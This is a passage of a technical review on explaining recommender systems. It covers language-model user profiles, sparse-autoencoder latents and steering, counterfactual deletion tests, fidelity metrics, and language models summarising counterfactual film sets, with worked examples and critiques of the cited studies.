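The ranker ρ receives only the profile o and sorts a set of films by how closely their encoded descriptions match it. R is the same set of films sorted by user u's ratings. The ranking score can be Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a text about a film, the ranker sorts users instead.

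Across the 24 film tasks, semantic consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and behavioural consistency from 0.46 to 0.96. On a second dataset, of clothing sold on Amazon, user profiles scored 0.89 for semantic consistency and 0.87 for behavioural consistency. The table shows some of the film results alongside ratings from 100 people, who judged on a scale from 0 to 1 whether each text fitted the plot.

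| What ELM wrote | Semantic | Behavioural | Fits the plot, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Positive review | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Negative review | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Funnier version of the plot | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Comparison of two films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| What a film shares with its nearest neighbour | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Semantic consistency seems to be a coarse measure. A positive and a negative review get almost the same score, and comparisons of two films score 0.86 even though people thought they matched the plots poorly. The score may mostly reflect whether the text is about roughly the right kind of film. A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a description of some other film would score. The same encoder made the film embeddings and checks the text, so an error in something the encoder ignores doesn't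 lower the score.

Behavioural consistency is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it also has problems. The test draws films at random and gives zero stars to any the user hasn't rated. The average user in the dataset rated about 154 films, or 0.25% of the catalogue. If the draw covers the whole catalogue, nearly every film drawn counts as one the user hated, though the user has probably never heard of it. And because the test scores a profile against the user's own ratings, a profile can score well by fitting the user even where the recommender mispredicts the user's ratings.

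In one experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues did compare profiles with the recommender's predictions. They shifted user embeddings in a chosen direction, such as towards funnier films. The shifted embeddings didn't belong to real users, so they checked the profiles against ratings predicted by matrix factorisation. The further the embeddings moved, the more consistent the profiles were with those ratings. They suggest that the shifts made tastes more extreme and so easier to predict, which would imply that ordinary users with mixed tastes are harder to predict.

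Even an accurate profile describes only the user's side of the calculation. In the five-film example, ELM's profile might correctly include a taste for 1970s thrillers without showing that this taste raises the score of a 1990s comedy.

### Splitting an embedding into latents

A single position in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning, because a recommender with 64 positions has to represent far more than 64 patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate these patterns. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is much wider than the input, but only a few of its numbers can be nonzero at a time. Each of these numbers is called a *latent*, and researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognisable thing. The method became popular in research on how language models work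 internally.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to recommenders, in a system called RecSAE that they revised in January 2026. They took the user embedding x just before the recommender compares it with items, and trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on it:

a = Top-k(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

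W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned numbers, and b is a list of learned numbers. The first line computes a value for every latent, and Top-k keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. RecSAE uses k = 8. The second line rebuilds the embedding from the eight remaining values. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. A latent that is never in the top eight would not be trained, so an additional training term uses these "dead" latents to predict the difference between x and x̂.

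For example, if a user embedding is (0.9, 0.2), b is zero, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the latents' values are the dot products 0.9, 0.2 and 0.84. With k = 1, only the first latent stays active, because its value is the largest. If the decoder uses the same directions, it rebuilds the embedding as (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Training over many users moves the directions towards recurring patterns, because that is the most effective way to keep errors low when each user is allowed so few latents.

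The reconstruction still loses some information. When Wang and colleagues replaced SASRec's embeddings with the reconstructed ones, NDCG@10 fell from 0.0367 to 0.0334 on Amazon groceries and from 0.158 to 0.121 on LastFM, a set of music listening records. Almost a quarter of the ranking quality on LastFM therefore depended on information outside the eight latents. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) tried sparse autoencoders on two recommenders of another type and found that reconstruction can harm one type of model less than another. They call RecSAE's earlier conclusions about arbitrary recommenders over-optimistic.

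### How RecSAE names a latent and checks the name

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from 2024, to name the latents. They first converted each latent's values to levels from 0 (inactive) to 10. For each latent, they collected the ten cases with the highest activation and randomly set aside five for the check. They put the other five in a prompt and asked the model for one sentence on what the "neuron" is looking for.

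Each case lists the items in a user's history, followed by the item the recommender ranked first. In one example, the history contains oatmeal, freeze-dried fruit and a variety pack of snack bars, all marked 0, and the recommended item is a strawberry snack bar marked 10. These marks are a little misleading, because SASRec computes the user embedding from the history before it scores any candidate, so the history, rather than the recommended item, activates the latent. The marks steer Llama towards naming what the recommender tends to suggest when the latent is active.

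For the check, Llama sees only the name and a new case, and predicts the level from 0 to 10. There are ten such cases, the five that were set aside and five random ones in which the latent was inactive. A prediction above 5 counts as "active". The score is

Precision = (active cases predicted above 5 + inactive cases predicted at 5 or below) / 10

Statisticians usually call this measure accuracy, since it counts correct answers of both kinds. A name so vague that Llama always predicts "active" scores 0.5.

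For SASRec on Amazon groceries, 157 of 1,004 distinct names scored at least 0.8. Wang and colleagues also named latents without a language model. They picked the word most characteristic of a latent's items (frequent in their descriptions and rare elsewhere) and checked whether it appeared in the new cases. Of 468 names produced this way, 131 passed. The checks differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but simple word counts clearly find much of the same regularity. Many latents group similar products, such as gluten-free baking mixes, even though SASRec was never given product descriptions.

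The evidence that latents are easier to name than the original embedding positions is weaker when measured by pass rate than by raw count. For SASRec on Amazon, 10 of 64 positions and 157 of 1,004 latents got a passing name, which is 15.6% in both cases. Across all 16 combinations of recommender and dataset, the latents had a higher pass rate in 13, a lower one in two and the same rate in this one. However, the published counts may contain a copying error, because they are identical for MovieLens and LastFM with two of the four recommenders.

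Three recommendation experts then rated 100 names that had already passed the automatic check. They compared each name with the items that activated its latent, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (highly similar), and gave an average rating of 3.89. This confirms that people agree with Llama about its best names, but it doesn't show how the other 847 names for SASRec on Amazon would have scored.

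### How many names would pass by chance

With only ten cases per latent, some useless names will pass. If Llama tossed a coin for each case, the probability of getting at least eight right would be

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

because there are 45 ways to get exactly eight right, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get all ten, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. Among 1,004 names, that would give about 55 passes. The actual number was 157, nearly three times as many.

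This comparison assumes that Llama answers "active" half the time when given a useless name, and that its ten answers are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The prompt states that most activations will be 0, which should make Llama answer "active" less often. If it did so at random one time in five, only 2.2% of useless names, or about 22, would pass.

Dependence between the answers, by contrast, raises the number of useless names that pass. Suppose the recommender suggests the same product in all five active cases, so Llama gives the same answer to all five. If that answer has a 50% chance of being right, and Llama guesses independently with the same odds on each of the five inactive cases, a useless name passes whenever the shared answer and at least three of the inactive answers are right. The probability is ½ × ½ = 25%, or about 250 names. This is an extreme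 case, but one of the latents that Wang and colleagues present, for decaffeinated coffee, has just two products listed under it. A better baseline would be to give each latent another latent's name and count how many pass.

The full range of scores is more encouraging than the figure of 157. Most latents on Amazon scored above 0.6, which means at least seven correct answers out of ten. Random guessing would do that well only 17% of the time. So the names generally carry some information about when a latent is active, even if most aren't accurate enough to pass.

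### Names that pass and are still wrong

One of RecSAE's latents for Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, is most active for three restaurants, Talula's Garden, Parc and Suraya. Llama labeled it fine dining with French-inspired cuisine and a focus on wine. Only Parc has the label "French" in the data, but all three restaurants are in Philadelphia. The latent probably reflects the city, because SASRec learns from which places the same people like, and people mostly eat out near home. The word-counting method did include "Philadelphia" among its top three terms.

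RecSAE's check would have trouble catching this mistake because its active cases are the strongest ones, which may well all be upscale restaurants in Philadelphia, and its inactive cases are random. Separating the two readings would require testing a French restaurant in another city and a pizzeria in Philadelphia.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case in a language model. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 sets of labelled texts and, for each set, looked for the latent in Google's Gemma-2-9B that best separated the two classes. One latent picked out Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that it was more active for a random Italian example than for a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o labelled this latent "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the examples GPT-4o saw included many Italian surnames from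 reference lists. If so, the label would also pass a check that used more examples from the same lists.

Labels can also be too broad. Another latent in the same model, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (an AUC of 0.99). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

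Matching latents to attributes already in the catalogue avoids invented labels such as "researchers". Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, did this for a recommender very similar to SASRec, trained on 20 million film ratings. For each genre, they found the latent whose activation correlated with it most strongly. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime, with an average of 0.44 over 19 genres. The best latent for animation was also the best for children's films. This method misses anything the catalogue doesn't record, such as a group of films that were once shown together in a promotion.

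### What a latent does to the ranking

Even a correct name may only say when a latent is active. To see what the latent does, put the rebuilt embedding into the dot product that gives the score of item i:

s(u, i) ≈ b · z_i + a₁(d₁ · z_i) + a₂(d₂ · z_i) + ...

Here a_j is the value of latent j, d_j is its direction in the decoder (one column of W_dec), and z_i is the item's embedding. The name describes when a_j is large. The latent's effect on an item also depends on d_j · z_i, which the check does not use.

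Suppose a latent activates with a value of 2 for people who watch horror films. If d_j · z_i is 0.3 for every film in the catalogue, the latent adds 0.6 to every score and the ranking stays the same. If the dot product is instead 0 for horror films and −0.3 for children's films, the latent pushes children's films down the list and leaves the scores of horror films unchanged. In both cases, the label "horror" would predict the activation perfectly, but "because you like horror" would be a poor explanation of how the latent affected the list.

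The direct way to test whether a latent affects the recommendations is to change it and see whether they change. Klenitskiy and colleagues describe this procedure, which researchers call *steering*. Researchers encode the recommender's internal numbers with the autoencoder, set a latent to a new value, decode, and let the recommender continue from the altered numbers. Klenitskiy and colleagues point out that raising a latent for some attribute will bring more of that attribute into the recommendations only if the latent has a causal effect on the recommender's later computation.

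Wang and colleagues ran this test on SASRec. They multiplied one latent at a time by −10 or +10 and, among users for whom that latent was active, counted how often the concept in its name appeared in the top ten recommendations. The table gives averages over the latents.

| Dataset | Latent × −10 | Unchanged | Latent × +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| MovieLens | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
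| LastFM | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

Other concepts moved by half a percentage point or less, so the changes were specific. This is much better evidence that the names are related to the ranking than the naming check is. But it is an average, which can hide latents with no effect or the opposite effect. A multiplier of −10 also pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction, to values that real users may never produce. Setting the latent to zero would only switch it off, which would be more informative for explaining an actual recommendation.

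### Popularity as a test case

Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular, and Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for the latents responsible. Their method, PopSteer, needs no language model. They replaced the items in users' histories with popular ones, and then with unpopular ones, ran both sets of artificial users through SASRec and an autoencoder, and measured how differently each latent j responded:

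d_j = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) / √((σ²_popular + σ²_unpopular) / 2)

This is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of their typical spread σ, and it is unrelated to the decoder direction above. PopSteer then lowers the latents with a positive d and raises those with a negative d, making larger changes when d is further from zero.

The Gini index is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 when a few items take all the places. On MovieLens-1M, using PopSteer to change all 4,096 latents lowered the index from 0.749 to 0.668, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.117 to 0.111. Adding random noise to the latents instead lowered the index only to 0.739. But when only the 1,024 latents most strongly linked to popularity were changed, noise lowered the index more than PopSteer did (0.739 against 0.747). In these tests, the benefit came from shifting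 a large number of latents together.

A later version, *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026), has a stricter control that makes changes of the same size and direction to randomly chosen latents. If any disturbance of the embedding were enough to spread recommendations more evenly, changing random latents would work equally well.

| Dataset | Gini index, latents chosen by Cohen's d | Gini index, random latents |
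|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.665 | 0.743 |
| BeerAdvocate (beer reviews) | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| Yelp | 0.814 | 0.826 |

The choice of latents clearly mattered on the first two datasets but made little difference on Yelp, where random latents did very slightly better under a stricter selection threshold. Ahmadov and Mansoury also lowered each group separately. Recommendations became more even when they lowered the latents linked to popular items and less even when they lowered those linked to unpopular items, as expected if the labels were right. On MovieLens-1M the first few latents had a large effect, unlike in the 2025 version, which used a different autoencoder and different artificial users.

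A latent's name can also fit the items that activate it most strongly even when changing the latent has little effect on recommendations. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained an autoencoder with 50 latents on the item embeddings of a recommender for Amazon fashion products, and had Claude Opus 4.5 name the latents. It gave six of them names related to women's clothing, which fit their most strongly activating items. Women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations for 50 users. Multiplying all six latents by 1.5 raised this share to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%.

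In a list of 50 products, one percentage point is half a product. The share kept rising as Alfasi and colleagues multiplied the six latents by larger factors, so the latents have some influence in the direction their names suggest. But other parts of the model probably account for most of the women's clothing in these lists, although halving a latent is a milder test than removing it.

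## Removing items from the history to test the stated reason

Editing a user's history is a more natural experiment than changing a latent, which feeds the recommender numbers that no user supplied. If an explanation attributes a recommendation to certain films, a researcher can delete those films from the history, run the recommender again and see whether the recommended film drops down the list. Researchers call this a test of *fidelity*, the usual word for faithfulness in this part of the field.

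In the five-film example, the smallest counterfactual set is thrillers C and D. Deleting both lowers the new comedy's score from 1.00 to 0.30, below the 0.45 it needs to stay on the list.

### Deleting from the input or from the training data

Removing a film from the history is simple when the recommender takes the history as input, as SASRec does. The researcher leaves the film out and recomputes the scores with the same model weights. Basic matrix factorisation instead uses a stored embedding for each user, learned from their history during training, so removing a film properly means retraining the model without it.

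ACCENT estimates the result of that retraining without doing it. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, built it on influence functions, a statistical tool that approximates how a model's learned numbers would shift if one training example disappeared. Take a recommended film r and a possible replacement r*. For each past film z, ACCENT estimates how much z contributes to the gap between their scores:

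I(z) = (ŷ_r − ŷ_r*) − (ŷ_r without z − ŷ_r* without z)

Here ŷ is a predicted score. ACCENT sorts the past films by I(z) and adds them to a set until their combined influence exceeds the gap. It repeats this for several replacements from the top of the recommendation list and returns the smallest set. The gap is the right quantity because a film that raises r and r* equally doesn't change which ranks higher.

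Tran and colleagues then checked the estimates by retraining two neural recommenders without the chosen films, for 452 MovieLens users. The predicted replacement took first place in 82% of cases for one recommender, where the removed sets averaged 2.8 films. For the other, where they averaged 4.7, it did so in only 57% of cases, so more than four in ten users would have got a false "what if" explanation. The typical error in the second recommender's estimated influences (0.36) was larger than the spread of the true ones (0.34). *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that ACCENT's greedy search can produce smaller sets but more errors.

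### Giving every film an importance score

Many explainers give each past film a number for its importance and leave it to somebody else to decide how many films to name. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. Imagine adding the films to an empty history one at a time and noting how much each one changes the recommender's output f. The change can depend on which films are already there, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

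φ_i = average over all orders of [f(earlier films and i) − f(earlier films)]

In the five-film example the score is a plain sum, so each film's SHAP value equals its contribution, 0.40 for C and 0.30 for D. The values change if f is 1 when the comedy is on the list and 0 when it isn't. Either thriller is enough to keep the comedy on the list, and the other three films together are not, so in each order, whichever thriller is added first gets all the credit. C and D then get 0.5 each, although deleting just one of them would leave the comedy on the list.

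The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the history. A history of five films has 32 subsets, but one of 95 films has about 4 × 10²⁸, so researchers use approximations.

LXR avoids this problem by training a network to produce the importance scores. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, 2024) presented LXR along with several measures for testing such scores. The training objective simulates removing films from the history, so the network learns to identify the films that matter most to a given recommendation. LXR works with any recommender for which one can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

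SPINRec, from Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, uses gradients directly. It writes the user's history as a list x, with a 1 for every film watched and a 0 for every other film in the catalogue. Then it gradually turns a different history z, the baseline, into x, and adds up how the score responds to each film on the way:

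m_i = (x_i − z_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(z + t(x − z))/∂x_i dt

SPINRec uses the histories of about ten real users as baselines, rather than an empty history. With an empty baseline, every film the user hasn't watched stays at 0 along the whole path from the baseline to the user's history. Such films get no credit, even though a recommender can use a film's absence as a signal. SPINRec computes a set of importance scores from each baseline and keeps the set that does best in a deletion test.

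The choice of baseline can greatly change an item's score. In the five-film example, C gets 0.40 when the baseline is empty but zero when the baseline user has also watched C, because x_i − z_i is then zero. The deletion test should catch such cases. Selecting by this test also gives SPINRec an advantage when researchers compare explainers on deletion tests, because it has made several attempts and kept the best one. Another explainer might also improve if it had ten attempts.

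### Fidelity measures

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared eleven explainers under one protocol. For explainers that score every film, they deleted a tenth of the history at a time, starting with the most important films, and checked after each of T = 10 steps whether recommended item i was still in the top K:

POS-P@K = (1/T) × Σ_t 1[rank of i after step t ≤ K]

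The bracket equals 1 if the item is still there and 0 if it isn't, so a lower POS-P is better. NEG-P is the same calculation with the least important films deleted first, and a higher value is better.

If we delete the five films one at a time in the order C, D, A, B, E, the comedy's score becomes 0.60, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The comedy is still on the list after one of the five deletions, so POS-P is 0.2. An explainer that attributed the recommendation to the comedies might use the order A, B, C, D, E, which would give scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20 and a POS-P of 0.6.

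POS-P and NEG-P are best read together. For LIME-RS on MovieLens-1M, with matrix factorisation as the recommender and K = 5, POS-P was 0.166 and NEG-P was 0.635, so the method's ranking of items was clearly informative. On Amazon fashion products, POS-P was 0.168, which would look excellent alone, but NEG-P was 0.172. Deleting the "important" purchases first did hardly more damage than deleting the "unimportant" ones first. Users in that dataset have only about five purchases each, which leaves little to rank.

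Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, find three faults in measures of this kind, which researchers adapted from work on images:

- They mix films that support the recommendation with films that count against it.
- They average over the whole history, although a useful explanation names only a few films.
- They delete a fixed percentage, which is 2 films for one user and 30 for another.

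Their remedy is to test a fixed number of the most important supporting films. Call these films E and the full history h. Barkan and colleagues use four measures of this type in the SPINRec paper:

- POS = 1 if the item is still in the top K after the deletion of E, and 0 otherwise
- DEL = f(h without E) / f(h)
- INS = f(E alone) / f(h)
- CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the item's rank after the deletion of E)

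Lower is better for all of these metrics except INS. When two films may be named, naming the thrillers gives a POS of 0, a DEL of 0.30 and an INS of 0.90, while naming the comedies gives a POS of 1, a DEL of 0.90 and an INS of 0.30. CDCG is 1 if the item stays in first place and 0.33 if it drops to seventh.

SPINRec had the best scores in nearly all of these tests, but removing the most important films still usually left the recommendation in place. One test on MovieLens-1M used a variational autoencoder as the recommender (a network that compresses a history into a few numbers and computes scores for the whole catalogue from them). The recommended film stayed in the top five for 90% of users after the two most important films were removed, and for 69% after four were removed. With matrix factorisation, it stayed there for 98% and 91% of users. People in this dataset have watched many films,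 and the remaining ones are usually enough to support the recommendation. An explanation that names three films may therefore identify the most influential ones even if removing them would not change the recommendation.

A deletion can also fail because the recommended item's rank was secure. Nguyen and colleagues found that items ranked first were harder to displace than items ranked fifth, especially on the larger datasets. DEL is useful here because it records a drop in the item's score even when its rank stays the same.

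How an explainer approximates its target quantity can matter as much as the theory behind it. Barkan and colleagues used the step-by-step version of POS to test two approximations of SHAP on matrix factorisation. One scored 0.812, the worst of all ten methods, and the other scored 0.431, close to the best score of 0.410. A poor score for "SHAP" in a comparison table may therefore reflect the approximation used rather than SHAP itself.

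### Histories unlike any in training

Deleting most of a user's history, or keeping only two films, leaves a history unlike those the recommender was trained on. Its output may then reflect the unusual input and reveal little about the original recommendation.

If two films supplied nearly all of a recommended film's score, keeping only those two should give an INS close to 1. For the variational autoencoder on MovieLens-1M, SPINRec's two most important films gave an INS of 3.6, and its four most important gave 4.5. The recommender was far more confident about the recommended film when it had almost no information about the user. The average user in Nguyen and colleagues' version of this dataset has 95 films. With only two, the network probably concentrates its predictions on similar films, while a long history spreads them over many tastes. The high INS shows that the two films can produce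 the recommendation, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed in the full history.

One response is to restrict which altered histories count. The Delft master's thesis *LLM-augmented counterfactual explanations* (Hasami, 2025) describes LiCE4Recommenders, which estimates how probable a history is and searches only for changes that keep it plausible. It can add films as well as remove them. Another response is to test the measures. *F-Fidelity* (2024), a paper from outside recommender research, takes good explainers, makes deliberately worse versions of them, and checks whether a fidelity measure ranks them correctly. Its own measure did this better than earlier ones on images, time series and text.

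The rule for when to stop deleting also changes the results. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, Nguyen and colleagues found that ACCENT pushed the recommended film out of the top five in only 15% of cases, against 76% for LXR. Cahlik and colleagues found that ACCENT succeeded in 99% of cases on the same dataset, though with a different recommender. The gap between ACCENT's two results is probably due mostly to the number of deletions. ACCENT normally stops as soon as it estimates that another film will take first place, which took one deletion on average in the benchmark. By then the original film may have dropped only to second, which is still in the top five. Cahlik and colleagues let every method delete up to 50 films.

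Success rates mean little without the number of interactions deleted to achieve them. One explainer for recommenders that work on the whole network of users and items removed its target items from the top three recommendations in 89% of cases. It deleted 9,785 interactions on average to do so, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

### Turning a counterfactual set into one sentence

Even a good counterfactual set can be hard to understand. ACCENT explained one recommendation of *The Devil's Advocate* with the set *Speed*, *Eraser* and *It's a Wonderful Life*, and sets in dense data are often much longer. In a study for the November 2026 CIKM conference, Cahlik and colleagues had a language model condense each set into a single phrase.

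Cahlik and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MovieLens-1M and used seven methods to find sets of films whose deletion from a user's history pushed the top recommendation out of the top five. Two of the methods, Jaccard and cosine, simply choose the past films most similar to the recommended one. They left out sets with fewer than three films, since a system can just list so few.

Cahlik and colleagues gave the language model up to 20 films from the set and up to 20 from the rest of the user's history, and had it complete the sentence "Because you watched ...". The input included each film's year and genres but not its title, so the model couldn't draw on what it had learned elsewhere about the films. They tried three small open models (Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B), each in its original form and after further training on pairs of sentences to prefer the higher-scoring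 one.

For a sentence T, a counterfactual set C and the remaining history R, the two main measures are

Correctness = (1/|C|) × Σ_{i in C} match(T, i)

Informativeness = Correctness − (1/|R|) × Σ_{j in R} match(T, j)

where match is 1 if the sentence fits the film and 0 if it doesn't. When a set has more than 20 films, a random 20 stand in for it. Correctness is the share of the deleted films that the sentence fits. Informativeness subtracts the share of the other films that it also fits, which penalises vague sentences. To decide on matches in the final evaluation, Cahlik and colleagues trained a small classifier on human judgements, and it agreed with people on 92 of 100 new cases. A second classifier rated linguistic quality.

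In the five-film example, C contains the two thrillers and R contains the two comedies and the drama. (The study would have skipped a set this small.) "1970s thrillers" fits both deleted films and none of the others, so it scores 1 for correctness and 1 − 0 = 1 for informativeness. "1990s comedies" fits neither deleted film but fits two of the other three, so it scores 0 for correctness and 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 for informativeness.

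The real scores were much lower than 1. Each range below covers the three language models before and after the extra training.

| Source of the set | Success | Films in set | Correctness | Informativeness | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 95% | 16.4 | 0.34–0.51 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 96% | 16.2 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.73–0.91 |
| LIME-RS | 84% | 18.5 | 0.32–0.52 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.59–0.86 |
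| SHAP | 76% | 20.8 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.71–0.87 |
| ACCENT | 99% | 10.4 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.64–0.84 |
| LXR | 93% | 15.9 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.66–0.85 |
| SPINRec | 100% | 12.3 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.64–0.85 |

Qwen3 8B with SPINRec's sets produced the most informative sentences. Their average correctness was 0.50 and their average informativeness was 0.22, meaning that they fitted half of the deleted films and 28% of the films that stayed. The sentences with the highest average correctness, 0.52, had an informativeness of only 0.13 because they also fitted 39% of the films that stayed. One sentence, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", scored 0.25 for correctness and −0.20 for informativeness. Like "1990s comedies" in the invented case, it fitted a larger share of the films that stayed than of the films whose deletion changed the recommendation.

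The extra training raised informativeness in most settings but sometimes lowered linguistic quality. For Qwen3 8B and SPINRec, informativeness rose from 0.15 to 0.22 while linguistic quality fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

The low scores could come from the language models or from the sets, and it is hard to tell which. The recommender never received genres or years, so no short phrase about them may separate a dozen influential films from the rest. Trying every combination of genre and decade on each set would show the best achievable score and how far the language models fall short of it.

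### Deleting everything the sentence covers

Cahlik and colleagues base their sentences on real deletions, so the sentences are better supported than most. But they evaluate each sentence by comparing it with the list of deleted films, and do not rerun the recommender after removing the films the sentence describes. If a sentence fits only half of the deleted films and also fits many of those left in the history, the success of the original deletion does not show whether the sentence is right.

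A stronger test would treat the explanation as a claim about the recommender. It would delete all the films in the full history that the explanation covers, and only those films, then run the recommender again. A broad explanation covers many films, and deleting that many will displace almost any recommendation. So the test also needs a control that repeatedly deletes the same number of films at random and counts how often the recommended item falls.

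The table applies the test to five endings of "because you watched". Suppose that thriller C is about spies and thriller D isn't.

| Ending | Films covered | Correctness | Informativeness | Comedy's score without them | Still on the list? | Random deletions of the same size that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1970s thrillers" | C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | no | 10% |
| "1990s comedies" | A, B | 0 | −0.67 | 0.90 | yes | 10% |
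| "1970s spy thrillers" | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | yes | 0% |
| "thrillers and dramas" | C, D, E | 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | no | 30% |
| "films" | all five | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | no | 100% |

The explanation "1970s spy thrillers" has an informativeness of 0.50, more than twice the best average in the study, but deleting the items it covers from the history leaves the comedy on the list. The deletion lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.60, so the explanation has some value, but it is incomplete in a way that the two original measures can't detect. The explanation "films" passes the deletion test but fails the control.

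The test would need little computation for a recommender that takes the history as input, because each deletion requires one more calculation. Deciding which films a sentence covers is harder. At 92% accuracy, the classifier from the study would misjudge about eight films in a history of 95, and some of those might strongly influence the recommendation.

This test would still miss some errors. The explanations "thrillers", "films from the 1970s" and "1970s thrillers" all cover exactly C and D, so the test gives the same result for all three, although they attribute the recommendation to different properties. To separate them, a researcher would have to replace C and D with recent thrillers, then with 1970s dramas, and see which replacement keeps the comedy on the list.

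### Attributions that already have names

A stated reason, which is a phrase, is closer to the recommender's inputs if those inputs are also phrases rather than a list of films. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) built such a recommender in *FIRE*, partly because they object to the common practice of treating customers' reviews as explanations.

FIRE still uses reviews, but converts them into numerical features. GPT-4.1-mini extracts from each review what the user needs (exercise, say) and what the item offers (a well-equipped gym), and a clustering step groups similar expressions. For each cluster, FIRE counts how often it occurs in the user's or the item's reviews and sums the accompanying ratings. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's view of the item will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP identifies the features that most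 influenced the prediction, and a language model writes the explanation from their descriptions and the predicted class.

SHAP is fast to compute for decision trees, so FIRE avoids the slow computation that makes SHAP awkward for long histories. The language model also has much less to guess, because FIRE gives it the names of the influential inputs, while in the study by Cahlik and colleagues it had to find a pattern in a list of years and genres. One can also easily run a deletion test by setting both numbers for the gym cluster to zero, running the trees again, and checking whether the prediction changes.

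These advantages apply only to FIRE's own recommender. A company that wants to understand an existing SASRec model would have to replace it with FIRE or use FIRE as a surrogate, with the problems that surrogates have. The cluster names depend on the language model that extracted them and on the clustering, so a cluster called "gym" may contain other things. FIRE also picks features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so some of them may have lowered the predicted score. If the writer presents such a feature as a reason in favour, the explanation is wrong even though the attribution was right.

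### Choosing the counterfactual that suits the user

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (Hasami and Mansoury, 2025) uses the language model at the start, to decide which films an explanation may mention, whereas the work described so far uses it at the end. Several counterfactual sets can be valid for the same recommendation, and ACCENT tends to choose popular films because they have a large influence on training. Someone who mostly watches obscure films may not recognise themselves in such an explanation.

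The method has Qwen3-8B write a profile of the user in under 300 words and converts the profile into an embedding. It then leaves out one film at a time, has the model rewrite the profile, and finds the film whose absence changes the embedding most. The method treats that film as out of character and stops ACCENT from using it. On MovieLens-1M, it excludes five films per user this way. A language model can word the same profile differently on another run, so some of the measured changes may be noise.

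The explanations moved closer to users' habits on MovieLens-1M. The average squared difference in popularity between the set and the user's history fell from 0.012 to 0.008 for users with niche tastes, and from 0.017 to 0.014 for fans of blockbusters. Hasami and Mansoury's results for niche users on Amazon video games are mixed, although they write that the method never harms performance. A second measure, which compares the whole distribution of popularity, got worse for those users, going from 3.83 to 9.13.

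Neither measure concerns faithfulness. A set that passes the filter can still be a valid counterfactual, and Hasami reports that filtering preserves fidelity. However, the filter favors explanations that seem typical of the user, which is close to selecting for plausibility, and a developer looking for an odd link in the data would want to see the films it excludes. It also leaves more users without an explanation. On MovieLens-1M, the share of cases in which ACCENT found no counterfactual rose from 14.6% to 21.2%. In the five-film example, ACCENT would find no counterfactual if the language model judged thriller C to be out of character, because the comedy would still score 0.60 and stay on the list even if ACCENT deleted all four other films.

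## Predicting the recommender's output from the explanation

Deletion tests check a stated reason by rerunning the recommender on an edited history. In another kind of test, a reader uses the explanation to predict what the recommender will do. If the explanation describes the recommender well, the reader should predict its outputs better than someone who has not seen the explanation. Researchers call this property *simulatability* and call the reader, who can be a person or another model, the *simulator*.

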